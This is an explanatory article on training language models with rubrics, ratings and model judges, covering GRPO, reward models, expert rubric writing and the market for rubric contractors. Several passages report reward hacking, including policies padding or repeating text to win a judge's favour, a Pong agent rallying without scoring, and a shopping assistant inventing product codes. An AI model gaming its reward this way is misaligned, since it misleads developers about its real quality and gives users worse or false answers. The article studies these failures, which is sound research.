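# Rubrics, Ratings and Model Judges for Training AI on Open-Ended Tasks

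## How a rating takes the place of a checkable answer

A large language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict an enormous amount of existing text, then train it further so that its answers are useful to the person asking. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, each answer receives a number called the reward, and an update makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A short program can compute the reward for a maths problem or a programming exercise, but no such program exists for medical advice, a research plan or a short story. The reward for these tasks has to come from a rating, increasingly given by a second language model that scores the answer against a written list of criteria, called a rubric.

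### One pass through the training loop

The model in training, known as the policy, writes several answers to each prompt. The answers differ because the model picks each token partly at random. Each answer gets a reward, and an update then shifts the policy's parameters slightly. This process repeats thousands of times with new prompts.

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a large training run at the Chinese company DeepSeek. At each step the policy answered 32 questions 16 times each, so every update used 512 scored answers, and the run lasted 10,400 steps. All the rewards came from rules. For maths, a program looked for the final result in a fixed place, such as inside a box, and compared it with the known solution. Code had to pass a set of test cases. A further reward of equal weight went to answers that kept to the requested format. The policy had no worked examples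 of good reasoning to imitate, yet its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Researchers call a reward verifiable when a rule or test computes it, so that anyone who runs the rule again gets the same number.

Suppose a parent writes that their two-year-old has had a fever since last night, and asks what to do. A rule-based program has no single final answer to check for. One good reply might start by asking whether the child is drinking and how alert she seems. Another might start with the signs that mean a doctor should see her tonight, and the two replies might have hardly a sentence in common. Giving the program a model answer doesn't solve the problem, because traditional programs for comparing texts mostly count overlapping words and phrases. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench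 and Chatbot Arena*, found such measures ineffective for questions like these. The parent's question is an open-ended task, meaning that no program can decide whether an answer is right, and many different answers may be good.

### Where the rating comes from

People could rate the answers. Zheng and colleagues treat human judgment as the gold standard, but also as very slow and costly. The DeepSeek run scored about 5.3 million answers, which would take one person about 44 years of full-time work at a minute per answer.

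So training usually uses human ratings indirectly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors ranked different outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second model to predict which output the contractors would prefer. This second model, called a reward model, then supplied the reward. It takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, with no stated criteria.

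The usual way to fit a reward model assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer *a* to answer *b* depends on their scores *r*:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}}$$

Fitting means choosing *r* to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares the result to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who wins. A gap of 0 between two answers' scores predicts an even split, and a gap of 1 predicts that people pick the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. However, the score doesn't show why an answer rated well. If contractors tended to pick longer answers, the model may have learned to favor length, and nobody could tell from the score alone. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes this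 criticism of reward models in general, and lists length, formatting and the quirks of individual annotators as the usual influences.

A judge is a language model that follows instructions in plain language. It receives the prompt, the answer and, in the cases most relevant here, a rubric. For the feverish two-year-old, the rubric might include "names the signs that call for urgent care", "asks how the child is drinking and behaving" and "gives no dose without asking the child's weight", with more weight on the first than the second. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces the idea of a rubric to educational measurement. It defines a rubric's criteria as explicit, organised, and separate enough for a rater to check each one independently.

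A rubric is a written list of criteria, and a judge is a model that reads the list and decides which criteria an answer meets. A reward model needs no written criteria, because its standard is in parameters that its makers fitted to past preferences. This difference matters when developers want to change the standard. *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, Wolfe's overview of the subject, gives the example of safety rules, which developers revise often. With a reward model, they have to adjust or re-collect the preference data each time, whereas with a judge they edit the rubric.

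In practice, developers mix these sources. For general questions with no checkable answer, Guo and colleagues used an existing DeepSeek model to judge pairs of answers. They queried it four times per pair, shuffling the order of the answers, and kept only the pairs with a clear winner. They then trained a reward model on the remaining 66,000 pairs, so its scores largely reflect the judge's preferences.

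A rater can also either score one answer alone (pointwise rating) or say which of two is better (pairwise rating). Christiano and colleagues chose pairwise rating because people were more consistent when comparing than when scoring. Zheng and colleagues see a similar advantage for model judges, since pointwise scores may miss subtle differences and may shift if the judge model changes. The drawback they see is that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of answers. Sixteen answers to one prompt need 16 pointwise ratings, or 120 comparisons if every answer is compared with every other.

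### What the update learns from a group of ratings

Once each answer has a reward, the training method has to decide which answers to encourage. A reward of 0.6 means little alone. It might be superb for a hard prompt and poor for an easy one. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, handles this by training an additional model, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, dropped the additional model and used the other answers to the same prompt as the yardstick. They named the method Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For a group of *G* answers with rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G, the advantage of answer *i* is

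$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. The update raises the probability of tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in answers with a negative one. To restrain the update, the original version caps how much changing a token's probability can improve the training objective in any one step, and it penalizes the model for drifting away from an earlier copy of itself.

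Suppose a judge scores four replies to the parent at 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.21, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The best reply becomes more likely, the worst becomes less likely, and the middle two contribute nothing. If the judge added 0.1 to every score, the mean would also rise by 0.1 and the advantages would stay the same. Uniform harshness or leniency is therefore harmless, because the policy learns only from differences within the group.

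If all sixteen answers get the same reward, every numerator is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. *AgentMath* (2025), a system for training models to solve maths problems with tools, adds a small constant to the denominator so that the division still works in such a case. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer. Likewise, if the reward is a weighted sum over rubric criteria, a criterion that every answer in the group meets, or that none meets, adds the same amount to each reward and does not affect the numerators.

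Dividing by the standard deviation can also make a tiny difference between essays count as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer. If one of four maths answers is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the advantages are about +1.73 for the right answer and −0.58 for each of the others. Four essays with scores of 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.70 get the same advantages. This hardly matters when the rewards come from a rule, because the gap between right and wrong really is large, but when they come from a judge, the difference of 0.01 may be noise or a slight bias toward bullet points.

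The basic version that Shao and colleagues describe also gives every token of an answer the same advantage. If the best of four replies opens with a pointless sentence, training makes that sentence more likely along with the advice that earned the score. Over many groups, such sentences should appear in losing answers as often as in winning ones, so the effects should roughly cancel unless the judge scores answers slightly higher for including them.

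The formula does not depend on where the rewards come from. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) still uses it in this form for maths, with a rule checking the answers. Gunjal and colleagues kept the training loop but replaced the rule with a judge. For each prompt, the policy, a model with 7 billion parameters, wrote 16 answers, the judge scored them using a rubric for that prompt, and GRPO used the scores to update the policy. They point out that a verifiable reward is then a special case, equivalent to a rubric with a single criterion that a rule can check.

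### From human preferences to prompt-specific rubrics

The idea of learning a reward from people is older than chatbots. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues applied it to simulated robots and Atari games. People watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one. Their choices trained a reward model, whose scores trained the policy. A one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips this way, without anyone having to write a formula for a good one. It needed 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to collect.

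In 2022, InstructGPT applied the method to a broad range of written instructions. Its raters preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. At the end of that year, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) used a model instead of human raters to pick the less harmful of two answers according to a written principle.

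In 2023 model judges spread through evaluation, which measures finished models without training them. The main justification came from Zheng and colleagues, who found that GPT-4's verdicts agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Other groups built models specifically for judging. *FairJudge* (2026) lists several from 2023, including Prometheus, which takes an explicit rubric as part of its input. Wolfe doubts that any single paper introduced rubrics to the field, and says that prompts for judges gradually became more detailed. By 2025 the field had HealthBench, a test of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians.

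Gunjal and colleagues then used such criteria as a reward in 2025, with about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. Language models wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt from a reference answer. On HealthBench, the best rubric-trained policy scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than one trained only on a judge's ratings from 1 to 10. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and that test, so some of the gain could reflect what this particular judge rewards. The policy trained on science prompts also did better on a multiple-choice science exam, by up to 7%, and what a judge rewards matters far less there.

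### The rating as a proxy

The parent wants good advice, but training raises a score. Researchers call this score a proxy reward because it stands in for the quality they want. Reward hacking occurs when the policy raises the proxy without improving that quality, or while making it worse. Even a rule that checks maths answers is a proxy, because a wrong argument can end in the right number. But there are few ways to earn that reward without solving the problem, whereas a judge that reads free text can go wrong in many more ways.

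Zheng and colleagues padded numbered lists with reworded copies of their own items, and judges often rated the padded answers higher. A bias like this skews a ranking somewhat in evaluation, but it compounds in training. If a few of the sixteen replies to the parent happen to repeat themselves and score slightly higher, dividing by the standard deviation can turn that small difference into a sizeable advantage, and more replies repeat themselves in the next round. This can happen even if the policy has no information about the judge, because its replies vary and the update reinforces whatever scored well.

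Because of this risk, Guo and colleagues did not use reward models for reasoning tasks. In the last stage of training, they used preference-based rewards for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because they had seen the reward rise while performance on programming contests fell. Christiano and colleagues saw the same problem in 2017, when a policy trained on a reward model that received no new human comparisons learned to play endless rallies of Pong without trying to score. The 80% agreement between GPT-4 and human raters is only limited evidence that a judge will stay reliable during training, because it was measured on answers from chatbots that nobody had trained to score well with GPT-4. After thousands of updates based on a judge's ratings, a policy no longer writes answers of that kind.

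## When a task needs a rubric, and why more training is expected to

Model judges can go wrong in many ways, so developers have good reason to avoid them when they can. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, advises making a task verifiable if at all possible. A program can then score the answers instantly and at almost no cost, because it needs no second model.

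### Four sources of reward

The most dependable way to grade an answer is with an executable test, which runs the answer and checks the result, but building one takes work. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes a training run on 1,700 expert-built coding tasks. In 1,000 of them, the policy had to change a real software project. Hidden tests that failed before the change had to pass afterwards, and tests that already passed had to keep passing. But tests only cover what somebody thought to test, so code can pass all of them and still be so tangled that the next programmer has to rewrite it.

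When a task has one right answer that can be written in many ways, the developer can compare each response with a reference answer, but simple matching rules often fail at this. Su, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Crossing the Reward Bridge* that such rules apply to surprisingly few questions even in structured subjects, and that results can get worse as the training data includes more free-form answers. They instead used a 7-billion-parameter model to compare the answers. A policy of the same size trained on its judgments beat a 72-billion-parameter model by 8.6%. The Chinese company StepFun made a similar switch for science and maths questions, and *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports an average gain of 2.0%. This kind of reward needs a reference answer for every prompt and measures only agreement with that answer, so it doesn't work for prompts where good answers can conflict.

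A rubric can cover such cases, and applying one is cheap. In a demonstration in *Autorubric* (2026), which used 402 prompts with an average of 7.4 expert-curated criteria each, judging 50 training steps cost about $12. The experts' time is far more expensive, at about $25,000 if each of those roughly 3,000 criteria took five minutes at $100 an hour. A rubric also misses whatever its writers left out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a case where judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the model from before training.

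The remaining option is a bare preference, where a rater picks the better of two answers without having to explain why. In the Conversations with Tyler interview *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, the host raised Kant's view that no rubric can capture taste. Foody, who runs Mercor, a company that hires experts to train AI, replied that people with taste could choose between pairs of responses until the model learned their preferences.

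That requires many comparisons, and each one is slow for professional work. In *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of models on real work products (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experts compared deliverables without knowing who or what had made them. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time.

A developer can choose among these by asking what two experts would agree on before seeing any answers. If they would agree on the answer itself, a reference is enough. If they would agree only on what a good answer contains, the task needs a rubric. If they could agree only after seeing two answers side by side, the developer needs to collect preferences. Sometimes they would disagree even then, and collecting preferences wouldn't solve the problem either. Mercor ran into this when it hired comedians from the Harvard Lampoon, a humor magazine,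 to write rubrics for jokes. Foody told CNN the trouble was that people find different things funny.

### Splitting a financial analysis

Many tasks don't fit neatly into one of these categories. Suppose a bank wants a memo on whether a company can keep up its debt payments next year. No program can grade the memo, but a program can grade parts of it:

| Criterion | Importance | How to score it |
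|---|---|---|
| Last year's operating profit was 3.2 times the interest bill | Essential | A model copies the figure from the memo, and a program compares it with 3.2 |
| The largest loan falls due on the date in the company's accounts | Essential | A model copies the date, and a program compares it |
| The attached spreadsheet recalculates without errors | Additional | A program runs the spreadsheet |
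| The recommendation follows from the figures | Essential | A judge reads the memo |
| The memo explains which assumption matters most to the forecast | Additional | A judge reads the memo |

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Huawei that divides criteria this way for questions about images. The model that extracts a value from an answer isn't shown the correct value, because it might repeat that instead of reading the answer. An answer that fails any essential criterion gets zero reward, so a memo with the wrong profit figure gets no credit for good prose. But if every memo in a group has the wrong figure, all the rewards are zero and the policy learns nothing from that group.

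The last two rows would still depend on a judge's rating even if a developer asked a model whether the recommendation follows from the figures and had a program confirm that the reply was "true". Yu and colleagues rule this out by requiring that the program check a value from the answer, never a model's opinion of it.

Their method raised the average score on 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points over training on the final answer alone, depending on the training data. The gain is modest, and most of those benchmarks ask for short answers. This is some evidence for splitting tasks up, but it doesn't show that the judged part of a long memo would improve.

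### The argument that rating will spread

People who expect ratings to matter more usually argue that models improve fastest on work that is easy to check, that most paid work has no automatic check, and that AI companies want models that can do that work anyway.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, AI researcher Jason Wei proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. By verifiable, he means that people agree on what a good solution is, each solution takes seconds to check, many can be checked at once, the result tracks quality closely, and solutions are easy to rank by quality. Preparation can make a task easier to verify. For example, a solution to a competition maths problem is hard to check from scratch but trivial to check with the answer key.

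A rubric is the same kind of preparation. A doctor might spend an hour writing criteria for advice about the feverish two-year-old, and a judge can then score thousands of replies against them, each in seconds. But doctors may disagree about the criteria, and the score may not track the quality of the advice.

Wei's main evidence is that most benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. This is weaker than it sounds because, as Wei also points out, benchmarks without quick, objective checks struggle to become popular, so there are few well-known tests on which the law could have failed. The law seems right as a rough tendency, but nobody has measured a proportional relationship.

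The claim about paid work has better support, at least for office jobs. *GDPval* covers 44 occupations whose workers together earn $3 trillion a year in the United States. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied the tasks from their own work, and the average task takes an expert about seven hours. Patwardhan and colleagues relied on human comparisons because automatic grading was too difficult, and they note that the graders often weighed structure, style and relevance as well as correctness. Still, many of these deliverables presumably resemble the bank's memo and contain plenty that a program could check.

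Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks that existing AI benchmarks cover barely or not at all. Mercor sells evaluations, so it benefits if people see a gap. It also chose the 29 benchmarks itself and acknowledges that an incomplete list makes coverage look lower. The bigger problem is that the map doesn't measure how much work needs a rubric. A task may lack a benchmark simply because nobody has written one, even if a program could easily check the result.

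### What AI companies do, and what they pay for

Several companies report that they already train on ratings. The clearest change is at DeepSeek, which used preference-based rewards sparingly for R1. For its next major generation, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes dropping conventional reward models and using rubrics for tasks that are hard to verify. The policy also acts as the judge, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answers.

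Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) mentions more computing power for reinforcement learning and a focus on both verifiable and model-generated rewards. xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) describes using reasoning models to score style, personality and helpfulness, which it calls "non-verifiable". StepFun uses a pairwise judge for general tasks and a rubric judge for research reports. None of these companies says what share of its training depends on a judge. So their reports show that the practice is common among large developers, but only DeepSeek's suggest that it is growing.

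The companies also pay people to write rubrics. *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, a February 2026 CNN report by Gold, describes the work of Alice Chiao, who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford. Chiao tests models on questions such as whether a child with a fever should see a doctor. Mercor's experts agree on a rubric with others in their field and use it to grade the model's answers. According to a Wall Street Journal article republished by Mint, Mercor, whose clients include OpenAI and Anthropic, hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025. It offered dermatologists up to $250 an hour and poets up to $150.

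Estimates of the market's size mostly come from people with a stake in it or from firms that serve investors. An analyst at PitchBook, which sells data on private companies, told CNN that the industry was worth at least $17 billion. Mercor's competitors include Surge AI and Scale AI, in which Meta invested $14 billion in 2025. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) announced in November 2026 that investors had valued Mercor at $20 billion, and described a network of "more than five million experts". That figure is Mercor's own count and is over 150 times the number of contractors it hired in 2025.

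Revenue is stronger evidence than a valuation. The Information, citing a financial document, reported that Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier, and that about 91% of it came from developers of foundation models. Zhidongxi's *The AI "data factory" behind OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a Chinese summary of that report, adds that Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, which would be about $400 million for those six months.

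Not all of this money buys rubrics. One contractor told the Journal about writing captions for video clips, and experts also write tests and compare answers. The figures show that AI companies will pay a great deal for expert judgment, but not how much of that judgment goes into rubrics.

### Could checkable tasks be enough?

The prediction could fail if developers find ways to check more of the work. Mathematicians can already write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. Simulation may make office work easier to check too. In 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, which had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practise in. In a simulated accounting system, a script can check whether the agent booked an invoice to the right account, but not whether the agent's email to an angry supplier was any good.

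Tests are worth building where they are possible. The training run on 1,700 expert-built coding tasks raised the scores of Kimi K2.7 Code, already a strong model, by 4.7 to 20 percentage points on six outside benchmarks. But those benchmarks include SWE-Marathon and Terminal-Bench, which also test software work, so the result is no evidence that tests can work for medical advice or legal drafting.

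Real-world outcomes could in principle replace ratings too, since the bank will eventually find out whether the company paid its debts. But training needs millions of scores, and outcomes can take too long to arrive. Wei gives the example of a new diet, which is quick to propose but takes years to verify. A good memo can also precede a default that nobody could have foreseen, so the outcome doesn't always reflect the memo's quality. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) instead turns open-ended tasks into multiple-choice questions, so a program can check the answers, although choosing a good answer is easier than writing one.

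Some predictions about checking are actually predictions about rating. In *LLM verification*, Cunningham (2025) expects machine verification to spread from proofs and code to the rest of knowledge work, with documents carrying a checklist of properties that models have verified. The sample checklist is a rubric with three judges. It includes "Central idea is novel" and "The writing is readable", with columns for Claude, Gemini and GPT.

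### Could skill carry over?

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that learns to reason carefully about maths also gives better advice. If it does, developers could leave the advice unrated. They trained copies of one 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts each, using the same training method and varying only the prompts and the reward. They measured open-ended quality with AlpacaEval 2, in which a model judge compares the answers to everyday requests with another model's, correcting for length.

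| Training | Open-ended chat (AlpacaEval 2 win rate) | Maths (MATH500 accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 71.6% |
| Maths prompts, rule checks the answer | 29.9% | 79.8% |
| Maths prompts, reward model | 34.3% | 78.8% |
| Chat prompts, reward model | 61.2% | 79.2% |

So training on maths graded by a rule did improve chat, but a little under half as much as training on chat did. A similar model that other researchers had trained on 230,000 checkable questions from many fields reached only 30.3%, so more checkable data didn't close the gap. The gap persisted on another benchmark that discounts length and formatting, so longer or prettier answers don't fully explain it.

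The starting model had no training in conversation, so part of the rise from 4.3% may come from learning to give a complete answer at all, and a finished chatbot might gain less from maths training. A model judge did the scoring, and it may favour some of the same qualities as the reward model, which would inflate the result in the last row. The experiments also used small models, and their reward model had no rubric, so they support training on ratings in general more than rubrics in particular.

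The maths column fits poorly with a strict reading of verifier's law. Training on chat prompts, which have no checkable answers, improved maths almost as much as training on maths did. Chen and colleagues also describe a study in which combining verifiable rewards for closed questions with rubric rewards for open ones worked better than using either alone.

### Could models write the rubrics?

If models can write good criteria, rating might spread while the market for experts shrinks. Gunjal and colleagues already used rubrics written by language models, though those models worked from reference answers. *Writer-R1* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model trained to produce rubrics for writing tasks, using 19,000 examples made by another model. Three versions of DeepSeek's model then revised their answers using its criteria. For one version, the revisions scored the same as those made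 with human-curated criteria. For the other two, they scored slightly higher, by 0.022 and 0.026 on scores of about 0.85. But this was a single round of revision, and a rubric that helps a model improve one draft may have gaps that only show after thousands of training updates.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) comes closer to a test of training. Its method compares answers in pairs, and for creative writing it used neither human preference data nor a stronger teacher model. People preferred the trained model's writing to the original's 70.5% of the time. On HealthBench, the method improved on the original model by 14.6%, more than training with a separate rubric for each prompt did. DeepSeek likewise reports needing only a small, varied set of human annotations for V4.

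Meanwhile, AI companies were paying Mercor 70% more than a year earlier. Both trends can continue for some time if models take over the routine criteria and experts move to the cases that models get wrong. Mercor seems to be preparing for a change, since it forecasts that foundation model developers will provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030.

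## Writing the criteria

Whether a doctor or a language model writes a rubric, the work goes through roughly the same steps:

1. Collect prompts like the ones people will really send.
2. Get a good answer to each prompt from an expert or another trusted source.
3. Draft criteria that describe what a good answer contains.
4. Reword each criterion until a judge can decide it without looking anything up.
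5. Mark how important each criterion is.
6. Add criteria for errors that answers are likely to make.
7. Score real answers with the rubric.
8. Revise it, for example by splitting criteria that nearly every answer meets and dropping those that favor worse answers.

The last two steps are easy to skip, but a rubric can read well and still rank answers badly.

### From "helpful and safe" to four criteria

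A hurried first draft for the parent of the feverish two-year-old might have a single criterion: "The reply is helpful and safe."

A criterion that asks whether a reply is helpful and safe bundles two questions into one. Suppose one reply gives detailed advice but unsafely recommends aspirin for a child, in whom it can cause a rare and dangerous illness called Reye's syndrome, while another says only "Please see a doctor," which is safe but unhelpful. A judge has to fail both. They get the same score as a reply that is neither helpful nor safe, so the policy gets no reward for meeting half the criterion. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) includes a style guide that splits "Includes the Greek alphabet and states that it has 24 letters" into two criteria for the same reason. The guide allows a compound criterion when the parts are useless separately, like a latitude and a longitude.

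Splitting the fever criterion gives "is helpful" and "is safe", which are still too vague. One judge might call a reply safe because it contains nothing harmful, while another expects it to say when to seek help. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared criteria that state the content to look for with criteria that leave the judge to work out what a correct answer contains. For example, "Explains that water expands when freezing due to hydrogen bonding" states the content, while "Provides a scientifically accurate explanation" requires the judge to know the science. The paper measured how well four judges agreed with a fifth, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Average agreement was 0.72 for criteria that stated the content and 0.61 for the others. Only 59 of the 5,386 judgments involved the vaguer criteria, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but agreement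 was lower on those criteria for all four judges.

Gunjal and colleagues set four requirements for a rubric. It should draw on expert knowledge, cover the different aspects of quality (including common errors), reflect which criteria matter most, and consist of items that a judge can decide one at a time without outside knowledge. Here is a short rubric for the parent's question, with their labels and weights:

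| Criterion | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Names a warning sign that needs urgent care, such as trouble breathing or being hard to wake | Essential | 1.0 |
| Says to dose fever medicine by the child's weight | Important | 0.7 |
| Stays under 200 words | Optional | 0.3 |
| Avoids recommending aspirin | Pitfall | 0.9 |

The aspirin criterion shows why expert knowledge matters, since many parents wouldn't think of it. The first criterion could still be stricter, because "such as" leaves the judge to decide whether a mild rash counts. A full list of acceptable signs would settle that. The *Rubricon* guide does this for a criterion about naming any actor in *The Princess Bride*, listing 18 actors in its improved version.

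Gunjal and colleagues phrase pitfalls positively, so that meeting a criterion always raises an answer's score when the weights are used to compute the reward. The drawback is that an empty reply would earn 1.2 of the 2.9 available points, because it stays under 200 words and doesn't recommend aspirin. The rubric also has gaps, such as the lack of a criterion for mentioning drinking. Expert-written rubrics are usually longer.

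### How experts write rubrics

HealthBench, OpenAI's medical test, is probably the best-known example. Working with OpenAI, 262 physicians wrote more than 48,000 criteria for 5,000 conversations, or about ten for each. Every criterion has a point value, which can be negative, and a grader marks it as met or not met (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reused some of the criteria to grade 3,474 of Google's AI-written search summaries. In that subset, 85% were criteria that physicians had written for individual conversations, and the rest were consensus criteria that apply to many. About 30% of the criteria described content to avoid.

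To check the consensus criteria, OpenAI had physicians grade the same answers independently, usually two to an answer. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that the choice of criterion explained no more than 7% of the variation in disagreement, so better wording would have removed little of the disagreement. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. When a prompt lacked context or was ambiguous, the odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high as for a prompt with no uncertainty, but this explained only about 3% of the variation. Most of the rest was particular to the individual case.

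For *PRBench*, Scale AI's test of financial and legal reasoning, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) had 182 professionals write 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria. The professionals contributed questions that they or their clients would care about, and the researchers discouraged exam questions. Each criterion had to be correct, test one thing, contain everything needed to judge it, and be objective enough for most readers to agree on the verdict. Together, a task's criteria had to cover a perfect answer without penalizing the same mistake twice.

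To weight each criterion, the experts first chose one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a number within that level's range. An answer could gain 8 to 10 points for meeting a critically important criterion and lose 1 to 3 for meeting a slightly detrimental one. Akyürek and colleagues say that choosing the level first makes the weights more consistent.

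A second expert reviewed and edited each task. An independent expert then marked every criterion in the rubrics as "agree" or "disagree", which gave 93.9% agreement. This is good evidence that the criteria are valid but weaker evidence that they are complete, because an expert checking a list can easily overlook what isn't on it.

Medical criteria also need to express the right degree of certainty. For *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), 14 Chinese clinicians matched the wording of each criterion to the strength of the evidence, distinguishing "suggestive of" from "diagnostic of". If the parent mentioned a stiff neck, a criterion should ask the reply to say that this could mean meningitis, because asking for "this is meningitis" would train the policy to be overconfident.

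### Writing rubrics from reference answers

Gunjal and colleagues tested whether a model could write the criteria. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts, changing only the source of the reward between runs, and used the physicians' criteria to score the results on 1,000 other HealthBench prompts.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
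| Judge's rating from 1 to 10, no reference answer | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating from 1 to 10, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, with a reference answer | 35.9% |

The model's rubrics improved by 3.9 points when it saw a reference answer while drafting them. Rubrics written without a reference answer did barely better than asking the judge to compare each answer with the reference and give a single rating (a Likert score).

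The best model-written rubrics beat the human-written ones by 1.1 points, which is too small a lead to show that models write better criteria. But the human-written rubrics had an advantage in this test because physicians on the same project had written the criteria used for scoring, so it is impressive that the model-written ones matched them. The model-written rubrics still depended on experts for the reference answers, so the method saves the work of writing criteria but not of answering the questions.

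Two other results cast doubt on steps 5 and 6, at least when a model carries them out. In a separate comparison, a policy trained with complete rubrics scored 37.2%. Removing the pitfall criteria didn't change the score, and removing the importance labels raised it to 38.8%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models write weak pitfall criteria because it takes experience to predict which mistakes a policy will make.

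A reference answer also helps less when it has little detail. One of their science prompts asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, and how "immulcifiers" (apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers") affect solubility. The reference answer says only that boric acid is more soluble in ethanol. From this, the model wrote seven criteria, including an "important" one for explaining how immulcifiers work. An answer that pointed out the mistake instead would fail that criterion. Cleaning the prompts first would have prevented this.

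A detailed reference can cause the opposite problem. Tkachenko and colleagues tried comparing answers with an expert's and turning each flaw they found into a new criterion. The criteria began to require the expert's particular choices. If the doctor's answer to the parent recommended paracetamol, for example, a reply that recommended ibuprofen could lose points for no good reason.

### Why one rubric for every prompt did worse

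Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics written for each prompt did better than one fixed list used for every prompt, though a fixed list takes much less work to write. Their list included "response is concise" and "response contains correct information". They attribute its worse results to criteria that miss what a particular prompt requires and how answers to it tend to fail.

A reply to the parent can be concise and correct without saying when to go to hospital. A criterion such as "Contains correct information" also requires the judge to supply all the medical knowledge. A general list no longer distinguishes between replies once most of them meet every item. *RubricRAG* (2026) reports a similar pattern in evaluation, where human-written criteria for a specific question were better at telling good answers from bad ones.

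General criteria are still useful alongside specific ones. For *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, physicians combined shared criteria, such as safety and communication, with case-specific criteria, and used more case-specific criteria for complex cases. When Zhang and colleagues trained a shopping assistant with prompt-specific criteria, it became much more helpful but also began to recommend the same product twice and invent product codes. Adding general criteria largely fixed these problems.

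### Testing the rubric on answers

An untested rubric can make a model judge less accurate. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues at Meta (2026) asked GPT-4o to pick the better of two answers from the JudgeBench benchmark. It was right 55.6% of the time with no rubric. With criteria it had written from the prompt alone, its accuracy fell to 42.9%, which is worse than guessing. When it read sample answers before writing the criteria, its accuracy rose to 66.8%.

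The full method reached 73.3% by repeatedly splitting and filtering the criteria. It starts with eight sample answers from two strong models. If more than two of the eight meet a criterion, a model splits it into finer ones. All eight replies to the parent would probably name some warning sign, so the criterion for naming one might become "names trouble breathing", "names unusual drowsiness" and "names signs of dehydration". The method then discards criteria that repeat others or favor a weak model's answers over a strong model's. It stops after 15 rejected proposals. The average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

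JudgeBench mostly tests knowledge, reasoning, maths and code, so it isn't ideal evidence for open-ended tasks. But accuracy also rose from 67.1% to 73.7% on about 10,000 pairs that people had compared in ordinary chats. Policies trained with the rubrics as rewards also beat those trained with other rubric methods on the hard part of HealthBench.

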